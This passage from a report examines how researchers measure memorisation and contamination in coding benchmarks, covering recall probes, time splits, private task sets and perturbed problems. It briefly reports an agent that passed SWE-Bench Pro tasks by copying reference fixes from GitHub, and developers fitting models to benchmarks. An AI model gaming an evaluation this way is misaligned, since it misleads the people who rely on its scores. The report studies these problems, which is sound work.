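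Without a description of the bug, a model can't reason its way to the fix in the usual sense. It may still match a short change by chance, because code is repetitive. If the changed block is a single `return` after a check for missing input, many programmers would write the same line. A patch with several blocks gives the model several chances to match one. If a model had a 5% chance of matching each block by ordinary prediction, it would match at least one block in about 14% of tasks with three blocks (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

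The researchers ran this probe only on Verified, so the background rate is unknown and may well be above zero. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, a model completed 4.3% of a set of Rust functions almost word for word before its final training on them. Those functions had at least ten lines each, and shorter patches could be easier to match. Running the same probe on recent changes to the same repositories, matched for length, would show how much of the 31.6% can be explained without memorisation.

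The differences between models are more informative than the totals, because every model was tested on the same short, predictable blocks. Successive Claude models scored 12.1%, 12.3%, 21.4% and 31.6%. The newer ones had either memorised more of these fixes or become better at predicting code in general. A control on recent changes would also help to separate these explanations.

### OpenAI's search for memorised patches

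Fixed prompts like these may miss memorised material that a different question would bring out. In February 2026, OpenAI described a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It could change its questions and instructions after each answer, and write the opening words of the other model's reply.

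GPT-5 knew the solution and might give part of it away. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information appeared after each turn, and graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For every strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples they published, one for each model.

The clearest example of recall is Gemini 3 Flash's response to django-11099, the task about usernames ending in a line break. Gemini had to produce the task's description and patch from only the benchmark's name and the task ID. It described the bug in nearly the original words, named the correct file, and gave the change that the gold patch makes in two places. The old code marked the end of a username with `$`, which in Python also allows a line break after the username. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which doesn't. Nothing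 in the number 11099 points to usernames, so Gemini must have learned the connection from its training data.

The other two examples are weaker. OpenAI asked Claude Opus 4.5 about astropy-13236, a task from an astronomy library, and Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code almost exactly. The gold patch deletes those lines. They were in the library's public source code before the fix, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the patch or the benchmark.

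GPT-5.2's example is django-11451, the task with the check for a missing username or password. The prompt included the task ID and the part of the issue's title about not querying the database when the username is missing. Returning early in that case is an obvious fix. GPT-5.2 also included the check for a missing password, which is harder to guess.

A model can recall the right line of a patch and still produce wrong code. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's answer the exact gold patch, but the model, which had labelled its patch approximate, put the new lines in a different place. Django's function first looks for a username supplied under another field name, such as email. The gold patch makes its check after that step, but GPT-5.2 made it before, so its version would reject every login that uses another field name.

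Three selected examples aren't enough to estimate how often models recall a solution. GPT-5 could hold 1,500 conversations across 500 tasks and three models, and OpenAI didn't report how many produced strong evidence, so the number could be three or several hundred. GPT-5 also kept rephrasing its questions until something worked, which made it more likely to extract a solution. A coding agent working on a normal task isn't given a task ID and asked to quote the patch, so it may never retrieve what GPT-5 extracted. But a model may have memorised something even if GPT-5 fails to extract it in 15 attempts.

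To estimate a rate, an evaluator could fix the number of turns in advance, publish the result for every task, and run the same procedure on recent fixes that the models can't have seen. Any "strong" ratings on those fixes would show how often the questioner leaks hints or the judges make mistakes. OpenAI did make one comparison, running its procedure on SWE-Bench Pro. It found far fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. In a later audit, however, OpenAI found that Pro wasn't a sound benchmark despite the lower recall.

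### Measuring recall of HumanEval

SWE-bench has received most of this attention. In *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing*, a paper on automated program repair (APR), Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recall of HumanEval-Java, a version of HumanEval translated into Java with bugs added, and Defects4J, an older set of real Java bugs. They gave a model the benchmark's name, a bug's ID and the first four lines of the correct code, asked it to complete the rest, and counted the two-line passages that matched the reference apart from spacing and comments. Completions averaged 0.16 matches on HumanEval-Java and 0.36 on Defects4J.

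The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old. Li and colleagues also used the newer GPT-5.4-mini, but only to see how many bugs it could fix. For the original HumanEval, they report a "medium" number of matches without giving a figure.

The study also measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next token. HumanEval and HumanEval-Java had the lowest values, but short, simple functions are predictable even to a model that hasn't seen them. One version of the measure also leaves out every token to which the model gave a probability below about 7%, and those are the tokens most likely to show that a text is unfamiliar. The study therefore doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much of HumanEval current models remember. The finding that one of Baidu's ERNIE models could reproduce 96% of the benchmark is more direct evidence, but it applies only to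 that model.

### From exposure to recall to success

These probes do not by themselves prove that a benchmark score is inflated, though they are often cited as proof. *Exposure* means that the training data contained a problem or its solution. *Recall* means that the model can produce the stored material in response to some prompt. *Success* means that the model's code passes the hidden tests. A model can train on a patch without retaining it, or retain it but fail to use it when solving the problem. It can also pass the tests without relying on memorised material.

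Recall raises a score only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail. Suppose Claude 4 Opus had memorised a useful part of the solution to all of the 31.6% of tasks that matched in the third probe, and could have solved 60% of those tasks without it. Even if memory turned the other 40% into passes, the score would rise by only 0.316 × 0.4, or about 13 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if some matches were chance or if the agent didn't use what it remembered, and larger if the probe missed many memorised patches. It is likely to be concentrated in tasks with unstated requirements, like the parameter name in django-14725, where reasoning alone often isn't enough.

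*E2E-SWE*, in which agents build whole projects from written specifications, reports data on both recall and success. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't download the original projects. On 13 tasks, more than three-quarters of the 12-token runs in Claude Fable 5's code also occurred in the original project. The same was true of Claude Opus 5 on 10 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8. Two programmers working independently are much less likely to write the same 12 tokens in a row than the same five, so this much matching code would be very hard to explain without memorisation of the originals.

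Yet copying seems to have contributed little to the scores. Claude Opus 5 completed 67.7% of the tasks. It did somewhat better on the 25 tasks where more than half of its code matched the original, but leaving those out would lower its score by only about 1.3 points. For Opus 4.8 the change would be about 0.7 points, and Fable 5's score would hardly move. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the tasks with an overlap of at most 14.4% on any task, so a model can do well on this benchmark with very little literal copying. These figures don't measure designs or algorithms that a model remembers but writes in different code.

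*E2E-SWE* also used new specifications and tests, which may be why copying helped so little. An agent that reproduces the original project still has to match a specification written for the benchmark. On SWE-bench, the tests come from the same pull request as the gold patch, so a remembered patch would pass them.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tests a case where a model has very likely seen the source code but can't easily use what it recalls. An agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, and their source code has been public for years. The hidden tests check only what the program does, and the agent can find out the correct behaviour by running the original, so remembering an unstated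 detail helps less than it does on SWE-bench.

None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests didn't look like copies. Their median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and their code was in 3 files instead of 15.

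Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 such tasks, suggests that exposure may not help because a model trained on source code can't necessarily reconstruct the code from observed behaviour. It compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may be unable to answer what B is.

However, the low scores don't prove that the models had forgotten the source code. To complete a task, an agent had to pass every test, and the median task had 770. The agent also had to discover most of the required behaviour by experiment, which *E2E-SWE* notes can be harder than writing the code.

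Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much recall contributed by forcing the agents to use a different programming language from the original. If the agents had been reproducing memorised source code, their scores should have dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models barely changed.

Besides reducing access to memorised code, the restriction pushed agents towards Python, which they chose in 51% of runs, up from 36%. Some may have been better at Python than at the language they would otherwise have picked. A model can also translate a program it remembers, so a good score in the new language doesn't rule out recall. A cleaner experiment would impose the same change of language on famous programs and on unpublished ones of similar size and difficulty. Losing access to memorised code should lower scores only on the famous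 programs, while any general effect of switching languages should appear in both groups.

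## Comparing scores on old, new and private problems

A recall probe can show that a model has stored a solution, but not how much that raises its score. A time-split test estimates this more directly. The evaluator scores the same model on problems published before its training cutoff and problems published after it. The model may have trained on solutions to the old problems, but if the stated cutoff is right, it can't have trained on solutions to the new ones. If the two sets are otherwise alike, the gap between the scores is the effect of exposure to those solutions.

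### GPT-4 and Codeforces

In March 2023, Horace He, a co-author of the APPS benchmark, reported that on some of the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 had solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that the 10 solved problems would all be the old ones is 1 in 184,756. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the recent problems may have been harder.

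Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with about 8,100 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them published after GPT-4's cutoff of September 2021. They counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough measure of how many copies the model could have seen. Among the old problems, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test, after adjusting for difficulty. Among the new problems there was no association, with a 95% interval from 1.4% lower odds to 1.4% higher.

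This comparison works even if the old and new problems aren't equally hard. If popular problems were easier in a way the difficulty ratings miss, popularity should also predict success after the cutoff. However, the median input in the public test cases was 18 characters long for problems from before the cutoff and 38 for those after it, and people had had less time to copy the newer problems to GitHub. Roberts and colleagues accept that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both exposure and performance.

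### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds the time split into a benchmark. It collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests and labels each one with its contest date. An evaluator can then test a model only on problems dated after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. The version in the paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024.

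Three models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after a certain date, which was August 2023 for a DeepSeek model, October 2023 for GPT-4o and January 2024 for Mistral's Codestral. The DeepSeek model came out in September 2023, and GPT-4o's stated cutoff was November 2023. If the contests had simply become harder, all three models' scores should have dropped at the same time.

Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench scores with HumanEval scores. Some models did well on both. Others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well only on HumanEval, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to it.

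A benchmark that relies on problem release dates needs a steady supply of new problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems released up to April 2025. A model with a later training cutoff could have trained on all of them, so the set has no problems that are certain to be absent from that model's training data.

### How large a gap has to be

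Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 old problems and 55 of 100 new ones. The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary with a different sample of problems, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{100}}\approx 0.068$$

The 95% interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points, so the model is probably better at the old problems.

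To find out whether the new problems are harder, the evaluator tests a second model whose cutoff is later than both sets. This model could have trained on either set, so a drop in its score mainly reflects difficulty. Suppose it solves 60 old problems and 50 new ones:

| | Old problems | New problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 70% | 55% | 15 points (±13) |
| Comparison model | 60% | 50% | 10 points (±14) |
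| Difference between the drops | | | 5 points (±19) |

Two-thirds of the original gap now appears to come from differences in difficulty. The remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of exposure. The interval runs from −14 to +24, so the result, which seemed clear without a control, is compatible with no effect or a large one.

Adding a control widens the interval because it brings in two more noisy scores. With these success rates, each set would need about 1,500 problems to reach a margin of ±5 points, and about 3,000 to give an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Problem-by-problem results can narrow the interval, because two models tend to fail on the same hard problems and this shared variation cancels out. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin in the example would shrink from ±19 points to about ±13.5.

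The comparison model is also an imperfect control. Old problems have had longer to spread across the internet, so even a model with a late cutoff has probably trained on more copies of them than of new problems. A model with a cutoff before both sets avoids this, but it may be too weak to solve most of the problems.

Sample size is also a problem for ranking models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates that separating neighbouring systems at the top of the leaderboard would typically take about 26,000 tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. The top ten systems all solve the same 285 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so those tasks can't help to rank them. If the tasks on which two systems disagreed favoured one of them more consistently, about 900 tasks could be enough.

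### Fresh issues from GitHub

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automates collecting new repository tasks. Its software links GitHub issues to the pull requests that resolved them and uses a language model to work out how to install each project. It then checks each task by running the tests before and after the fix, as SWE-bench does. The team runs every model five times in the same harness with the same prompts, and flags any result that includes issues older than the model's release.

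In one comparison, all seven open models tested did worse on issues from March and April 2025 than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had the largest drop, from 39.7% to 21.3%, while Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 11.3% to 9.3%.

Contamination could explain the lower scores on new tasks, but so could differences in task quality. People screened SWE-bench Verified for vague issues and unfair tests. SWE-rebench uses a language model to judge whether a task's tests are fair, and the model agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time. If more of the new tasks are impossible, even a model that has memorised nothing will score lower on them.

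Comparing two versions of DeepSeek-V3 avoids this problem, because both were tested on the same tasks. The March 2025 version scored 4.5 points higher than the December 2024 version on Verified, but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. The improvement may therefore have been specific to Verified. With only about 100 new tasks, though, the results can't rule out an equal improvement on both.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which introduced another refreshed benchmark called SWE-bench-Live, reports a similar drop. The best result on its new issues was 19.25%, compared with 43.20% on Verified. The best system solved 22.96% of new issues from the original SWE-bench projects but only 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. All the issues were recent, so date can't explain that difference, but the models' familiarity with the original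 projects could. Liang and colleagues' finding that models were better at naming faulty files in those projects is consistent with this explanation.

Scores on small batches of new tasks can vary widely. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's 48 new tasks. In February it solved 65.3% of 57 new tasks and led the table, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. That was a gain of almost 14 points, and GPT-5.2 on its medium setting gained about 13. The February tasks may have been easier, but the rules had also changed. AI Productivity reports that the February update removed an 80-step limit on each attempt and took worked demonstrations out of the prompt.

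AI Productivity also notes that models with nearly equal scores of about 80% on an older benchmark were almost six points apart on the fresh tasks, and suggests that this gap reveals how some of them got their earlier scores. Six points on 57 tasks is between three and four tasks, so chance could easily explain the gap. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, starting with 110 Python tasks from March to May 2026.

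### Recalled answers from Stack Overflow

A time split also works for questions about code. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (*Beyond Code Snippets*, 2026) collected 1,318 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and matched them to 134 open-source Java projects. Each question had an answer that the person asking had accepted. They gave 482 of the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o without the projects' code. Language models then graded each reply from 1 to 10, using the accepted answer as a reference.

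Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009 and 0.0024). Some replies were also nearly word-for-word copies of the accepted answers, which supports the researchers' view that the models were recalling many of them.

The study had no comparison model with a later cutoff, so it couldn't measure whether the newer questions were harder. There is some reason to think they were. Alebachew and colleagues note that developers increasingly take their questions to chatbots, so the ones that still reach Stack Overflow may be those that chatbots can't answer. A recent question may also concern a version of the software released after the model was trained. In that case the model lacks a fact about the software, which is different from lacking a memorised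 answer.

Letting Claude search the project's files did not close the gap, since its average rose by 0.41 on the old questions and by 0.24 on the new ones. The copied replies are hard to interpret individually. In one, the model told the user to replace Java's basic type `int` with the related type `Integer`, a standard fix that many programmers would suggest in similar words.

### Disputed cutoffs, reused ideas and web access

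Splitting problems by date requires knowing the model's training cutoff. In their Stack Overflow study, Alebachew and colleagues put GPT-4o's cutoff at 1 June 2024, which is later than the May 2024 release they give for the version they tested. Jain and colleagues used November 2023. If the earlier date is right, the Stack Overflow study counted about seven months of unseen questions as old, which would tend to make the gap between old and new questions look too small.

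A published cutoff may not cover every stage of training either. Roberts and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged using a small amount of data from after the cutoff for GPT-4. An evaluator can exclude problems from the several months around the cutoff, though this leaves a smaller sample.

A new contest problem may also need the same algorithm as one from 2015, even if the story around it is different. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of overlap for most of the Codeforces problems they checked against Olmo 3's training data. A time split can only detect an advantage on particular published problems. If a model scores equally well on problems from before and after its cutoff, it may have derived its answers, or it may have retrieved familiar algorithms in both cases.

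An agent with internet access can look up a fix without having memorised it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the public benchmark.

A time split won't reveal this kind of copying, because the fix for a new issue appears on GitHub as soon as the project merges it. Looking up fixes could also hide an effect of memorisation by raising scores on both old and new problems. In the revised benchmark, the agent can connect only to the model, and its copy of the repository doesn't include the later commits with the fix.

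Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of which had faulty tests. Without internet access, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 that remain. It may be reasoning, recalling the public fixes, or doing both, but because its score is so close to the maximum, comparing scores can reveal little about which.

### SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks

Evaluators can use problems that were never public instead of waiting for new public ones. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes three sets of tasks. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the source code. The researchers hoped this would discourage AI companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, bought from startups. Scale keeps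 the tasks secret but publishes the scores. It also holds back 858 tasks from other open-source projects to check later whether models have overfitted to the public set.

In Scale's early runs, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. With these sample sizes, the margin of error on each gap is a little over 5 points, so GPT-5's 8.2-point drop is probably real, but Claude's 4.9-point drop could be chance.

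The gap looks much larger in the paper, where GPT-5 on its high setting scored 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the private one. Its public score had risen by almost 19 points since the earlier run, while its private score had hardly changed. Scale's page mixes runs limited to 50 turns with runs limited to 250, so different settings may explain much of the rise. Public and private scores are comparable only if the model had the same harness and limits for both.

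More recent models still do worse on the private set. Morph, a software company, read Scale's leaderboards on 14 September 2026 and found that GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the private ones. Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards but scored 10.0 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. Scale ran both models in the same minimal harness. Each drop is larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference between the two drops is not, so there is little basis for saying that GPT-5.4 relied more on memory than Muse Spark 1.1.

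These gaps don't isolate memorisation, because the private tasks come from different projects. A model may do worse on them because its training data didn't include the fixes or the rest of the code, or because the tasks are harder. A startup choosing a model for its own code may not care which, since all of these could affect its work. To isolate the effect of memorising particular fixes, an evaluator would need to randomly split tasks from the same projects and publish only half of them.

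Small gaps are hard to interpret even when the public and private sets are the same size. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored from 0.8 points lower to 9.6 points higher on the public tasks. With 500 tasks in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points for any one model. The paper treats the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as direct evidence of memorisation.

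### Newly written tasks in DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE

Buying private code is expensive. Writing new tasks for public projects costs less, and although a model may have seen the code, nobody has published the requested change. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 such tasks in 91 repositories, with handwritten tests for each task. In an example from *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the agent must extend a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list, as they can in Python.

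That mid-2026 article ranked GPT-5.5 first with 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 second with 58%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%, a range of 0.9 points, or about one task.

ExpertCrowd-SWE is a newer benchmark of the same type, released in November 2026 by Toptal, a company that runs a network of freelance engineers. For each task, engineers who knew the project well wrote a request for a change, their own solution and a grading program. They could not base a task on a bug with a public fix. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the 100 finished tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. They published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

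Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7% under a grading program that gives partial credit. Only 26.6% of Claude's attempts and 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's earned full marks.

The researchers calculated two margins of error for each score. Claude's score would vary by about ±1.9 points if it attempted the same tasks again, but by ±4.7 points with a different sample of similar tasks. A leaderboard that reports only the first margin makes its rankings look more certain than they are. In a task-by-task comparison of the two models, Claude leads by 3.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +9.7, so either model could be better.

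Toptal's team chose tasks that current models found difficult, and the tasks are also longer, so the gap between 67.3% and a score of 99% on an older benchmark can't all be attributed to memorisation. Vrdoljak and colleagues add that the repositories are public and probably in the models' training data. The benchmark prevents a model from recalling the requested change, but the model can still benefit from knowing the project.

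### What secrecy buys and costs

A new public problem stops being useful once the next generation of models has trained on it. A private problem can last longer because nobody can post its solution online or copy it into a set of practice exercises. Evaluators can then compare models with different training cutoffs on the same private problems, without having to find problems published after every model's cutoff.

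The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set because it could read them. Nobody outside Scale and its partners can do the same for the 276 private tasks, and hidden faults could produce a gap that looks like memorisation. If 30% of the public tasks and 40% of the private ones were impossible, a model that solved 60% of the rest of each set would score 42% on the public set and 36% on the private one without having memorised anything. Roberts and colleagues also warn that groups working in private may duplicate one another's efforts, and that private benchmarks may become too expensive to maintain.

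Private tasks can also leak when they are used for testing. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally has to send the task and parts of the code to the developer's servers. ExpertCrowd-SWE's results come from 3,495 such runs. The reference solutions stayed private, but each run produced a request and an attempted answer, which could enter the training data if the developer trains on customer logs. A developer also fits its models to the private tasks, even without reading them, if it uses the scores to choose between model versions. The same can happen with HumanEval.

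Publishing some tasks and keeping the rest private, as Toptal did, lets outsiders inspect a sample. It also allows a later test, because future models may train on the 24 public tasks but not on the 76 private ones. With so few public tasks, a gap between the two groups would have to be larger than about 11 points to stand out from the normal variation in scores, for a model whose scores vary as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. The evaluator would also need to subtract the gap that today's models already show, in case the public tasks were easier from the start.

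## Changing known problems and watching the score

Old, new and private problems usually differ in several ways, so a gap between a model's scores on them is hard to explain. An evaluator can instead keep an old problem and change one thing about it, a controlled change that researchers call a perturbation. If a model solved the original by recalling a stored solution, removing the cue for that solution should lower its score. But the change may also make the problem harder, which would lower the score even of a model that had memorised nothing.

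### One function changed in four ways

One HumanEval problem asks for the number of vowels in a word, with y counting as a vowel only at the end. For "ACEDY" the answer is 3. Suppose a model has to fix this version, which ignores the rule about y and returns 2:

```python
def vowels_count(s):
    total = 0
    for ch in s:
        if ch in "aeiouAEIOU":
            total += 1
    return total
```

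An evaluator can change the wording, the names, the structure of the code or the required behaviour:

| What changes | Example | Why the score might fall without any lost recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | "Say how many vowels a word has, including a final y" | The new description is vaguer or leaves something out |
| Names only | `vowels_count` becomes `f1`, `total` becomes `v2` | The old names explained what the code was for |
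| Structure, with the same behaviour | The `for` loop becomes a `while` loop with a counter | The new form is longer or less common, so slips are more likely |
| Required behaviour | Count only lower-case vowels | The new task is harder |

Structural changes are possible only in tasks that supply code to work on, such as bug fixing or predicting a program's output, so they cannot be made to HumanEval itself.

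A steady score doesn't prove that the model reasoned. The string `aeiouAEIOU` remains after the changes to wording, names and structure, and a model could recognise the problem from that string alone.

When the required behaviour changes, the wrong answers can be more informative than the score. If a vowel-counting problem is changed to count only lower-case vowels, the correct answer for "ACEDY" changes from 3 to 0. A model whose code still returns 3 has solved the old problem. It may have recalled the old solution or misread the new description, but extra difficulty alone would rarely lead to that answer.

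### EvoEval's rewritten HumanEval problems

*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, a collection of 828 problems that GPT-4 made by rewriting HumanEval. Two of its sets keep each task but lengthen or shorten its description. The other five change the task by adding requirements, setting it in an unusual story, altering a small detail, combining two problems, or supplying helper functions. GPT-4 also wrote reference solutions and tests for the new tasks, and the researchers checked every new problem by hand.

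Across 51 models, scores on the five sets of changed tasks were on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval. The drop for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%. These percentages are relative to each model's HumanEval score. GPT-4, for example, solved 82.3% of HumanEval and 52.0% of the problems with added requirements, a drop of 30 percentage points, or 37%.

Xia and colleagues suggest that leaked solutions had inflated some HumanEval scores. The average drop doesn't measure this inflation, because the drop depended heavily on the type of change. Scores fell by 78.1% for combined problems and 58.7% for added requirements, but by only about 5% for small changes and for problems with helper functions.

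Combining problems can lower a score without any loss of recall. Xia and colleagues chained pairs of HumanEval functions so that the output of one became the input of the other. GPT-4 had solved both functions separately in 1,018 pairs, but it solved only 766 (75%) of the chained versions. A model that gets each function right 87% of the time would do about equally well, since 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.76.

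The set with small changes is better evidence, because the difficulty stays roughly the same. Its 5.0% drop understates the effect, because the 100 problems it starts from are easier than HumanEval as a whole. When Xia and colleagues compared scores on the same 100 problems before and after the change, the drop was 24.0%.

Rewording alone had a small effect. Models trained to follow instructions scored 3.4% lower with longer descriptions and 4.0% lower with shorter ones, while models without that training improved slightly. This fits the idea that some instruction-following models had adapted to HumanEval's exact wording. All of the models are from early 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method may also have favoured GPT-4, because it revised each new problem until two GPT-4 solutions gave the same outputs.

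### Swapped and obscured names

The Python line `len, print = print, len` swaps the names of the function that measures length and the function that displays text, so any code after it has to call `print` to get a length. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) added a line like this to each of 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a corrected version.

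Every model they tested this way preferred the wrong code, and in some families the larger models preferred it more strongly. The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was right. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's did so 10% to 18% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were systematically biased towards the wrong version.

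The wrong option was always a function that had been public on GitHub, so a model could have preferred it because it had memorised that function or because Python programmers almost always use `len` for lengths. Running the same test on newly written functions would help to separate these two explanations. Redefining operators such as `+` extends the idea.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, changed names without changing what the code does. They asked models to predict the output of 37 programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They replaced the names in four ways: with numbered placeholders such as `var1`, with lookalike strings of similar characters, with terms from another field such as medicine, and with misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The results on LiveCodeBench were:

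| Model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Lookalike names lowered these models' scores by between 7.5 and 23.8 points, while misleading names lowered them by at most 5.5. Both remove the familiar name, so the difference isn't fully explained by Le and colleagues' conclusion that familiar names help models recall memorised code. Lookalike names are probably just hard to tell apart, for people as well as models.

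A second experiment gives better evidence of recall. The researchers changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs should also change, then counted how often each model gave the old output. GPT-4o did this 13 times on LiveCodeBench with the original names, 5 times with lookalikes and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it 9, 5 and 3 times. DeepSeek V3 never did. Some of these matches could be mistakes in working through a similar input, but such mistakes alone don't explain why the matches became rarer when the names changed.

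*RepoReasoner* (2026) also tests output prediction with changed inputs and outputs, using code from whole repositories. Qwen-2.5-14B's success rate fell from 50.8% to 42.0%. The rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a related model trained on examples of worked reasoning, fell less, from 46.8% to 43.8%. *RepoReasoner* treats the falls as evidence of memorisation, but new inputs can also be harder to trace.

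Names also help readers understand what code does. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise a class that implements the game Minesweeper, it identified the game from the original code. With the names hidden, it described the code line by line and never named the game. Its average score for summarising ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. A programmer would also find the task harder without names, so such a drop isn't evidence of memorisation.

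### Rewriting SWE-bench repositories

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied all four of the following changes to SWE-bench Verified, separately and together:

- A language model rewrote the issue text, and a person checked that the meaning was the same.
- A translation layer gave the project's files, classes and functions new names. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`. The layer translated the agent's commands back before running them.
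- A program reordered functions and classes within files.
- A coding agent rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten repository only if the tests that had passed still passed and the bug still made the other tests fail. They made three versions of every task for each change and averaged the results. The share of tasks solved was:

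| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage. Reordering and rewriting affected only the files or code that the gold patch edits, so the table may understate the effect they would have across a whole repository.

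New names caused most of the drop in scores, mainly by making it harder for agents to find the right code. Over 80% of the extra steps in the altered repositories were for navigating, searching, reading and running small experiments. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. The limit was 250 steps, so agents might have failed other tasks only because they ran out of steps.

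To check whether the changes simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench issues from after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. On Verified, the model solved about 24% fewer tasks with the changes. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, and a sample this small can't rule out an effect of that size.

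The number of steps is more convincing evidence. The changes increased GPT-5.4-mini's average number of steps by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new issues. If unfamiliar names made every repository equally hard to search, the two increases should have been closer. The model therefore seems to have had an advantage in SWE-bench's well-known projects. This points to knowledge of where things are in Django and similar projects more than to memorised patches. Similarly, Prathifkumar and colleagues found that a list of files removed most of Claude's advantage in naming the faulty file.

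### Altered bugs in Java programs

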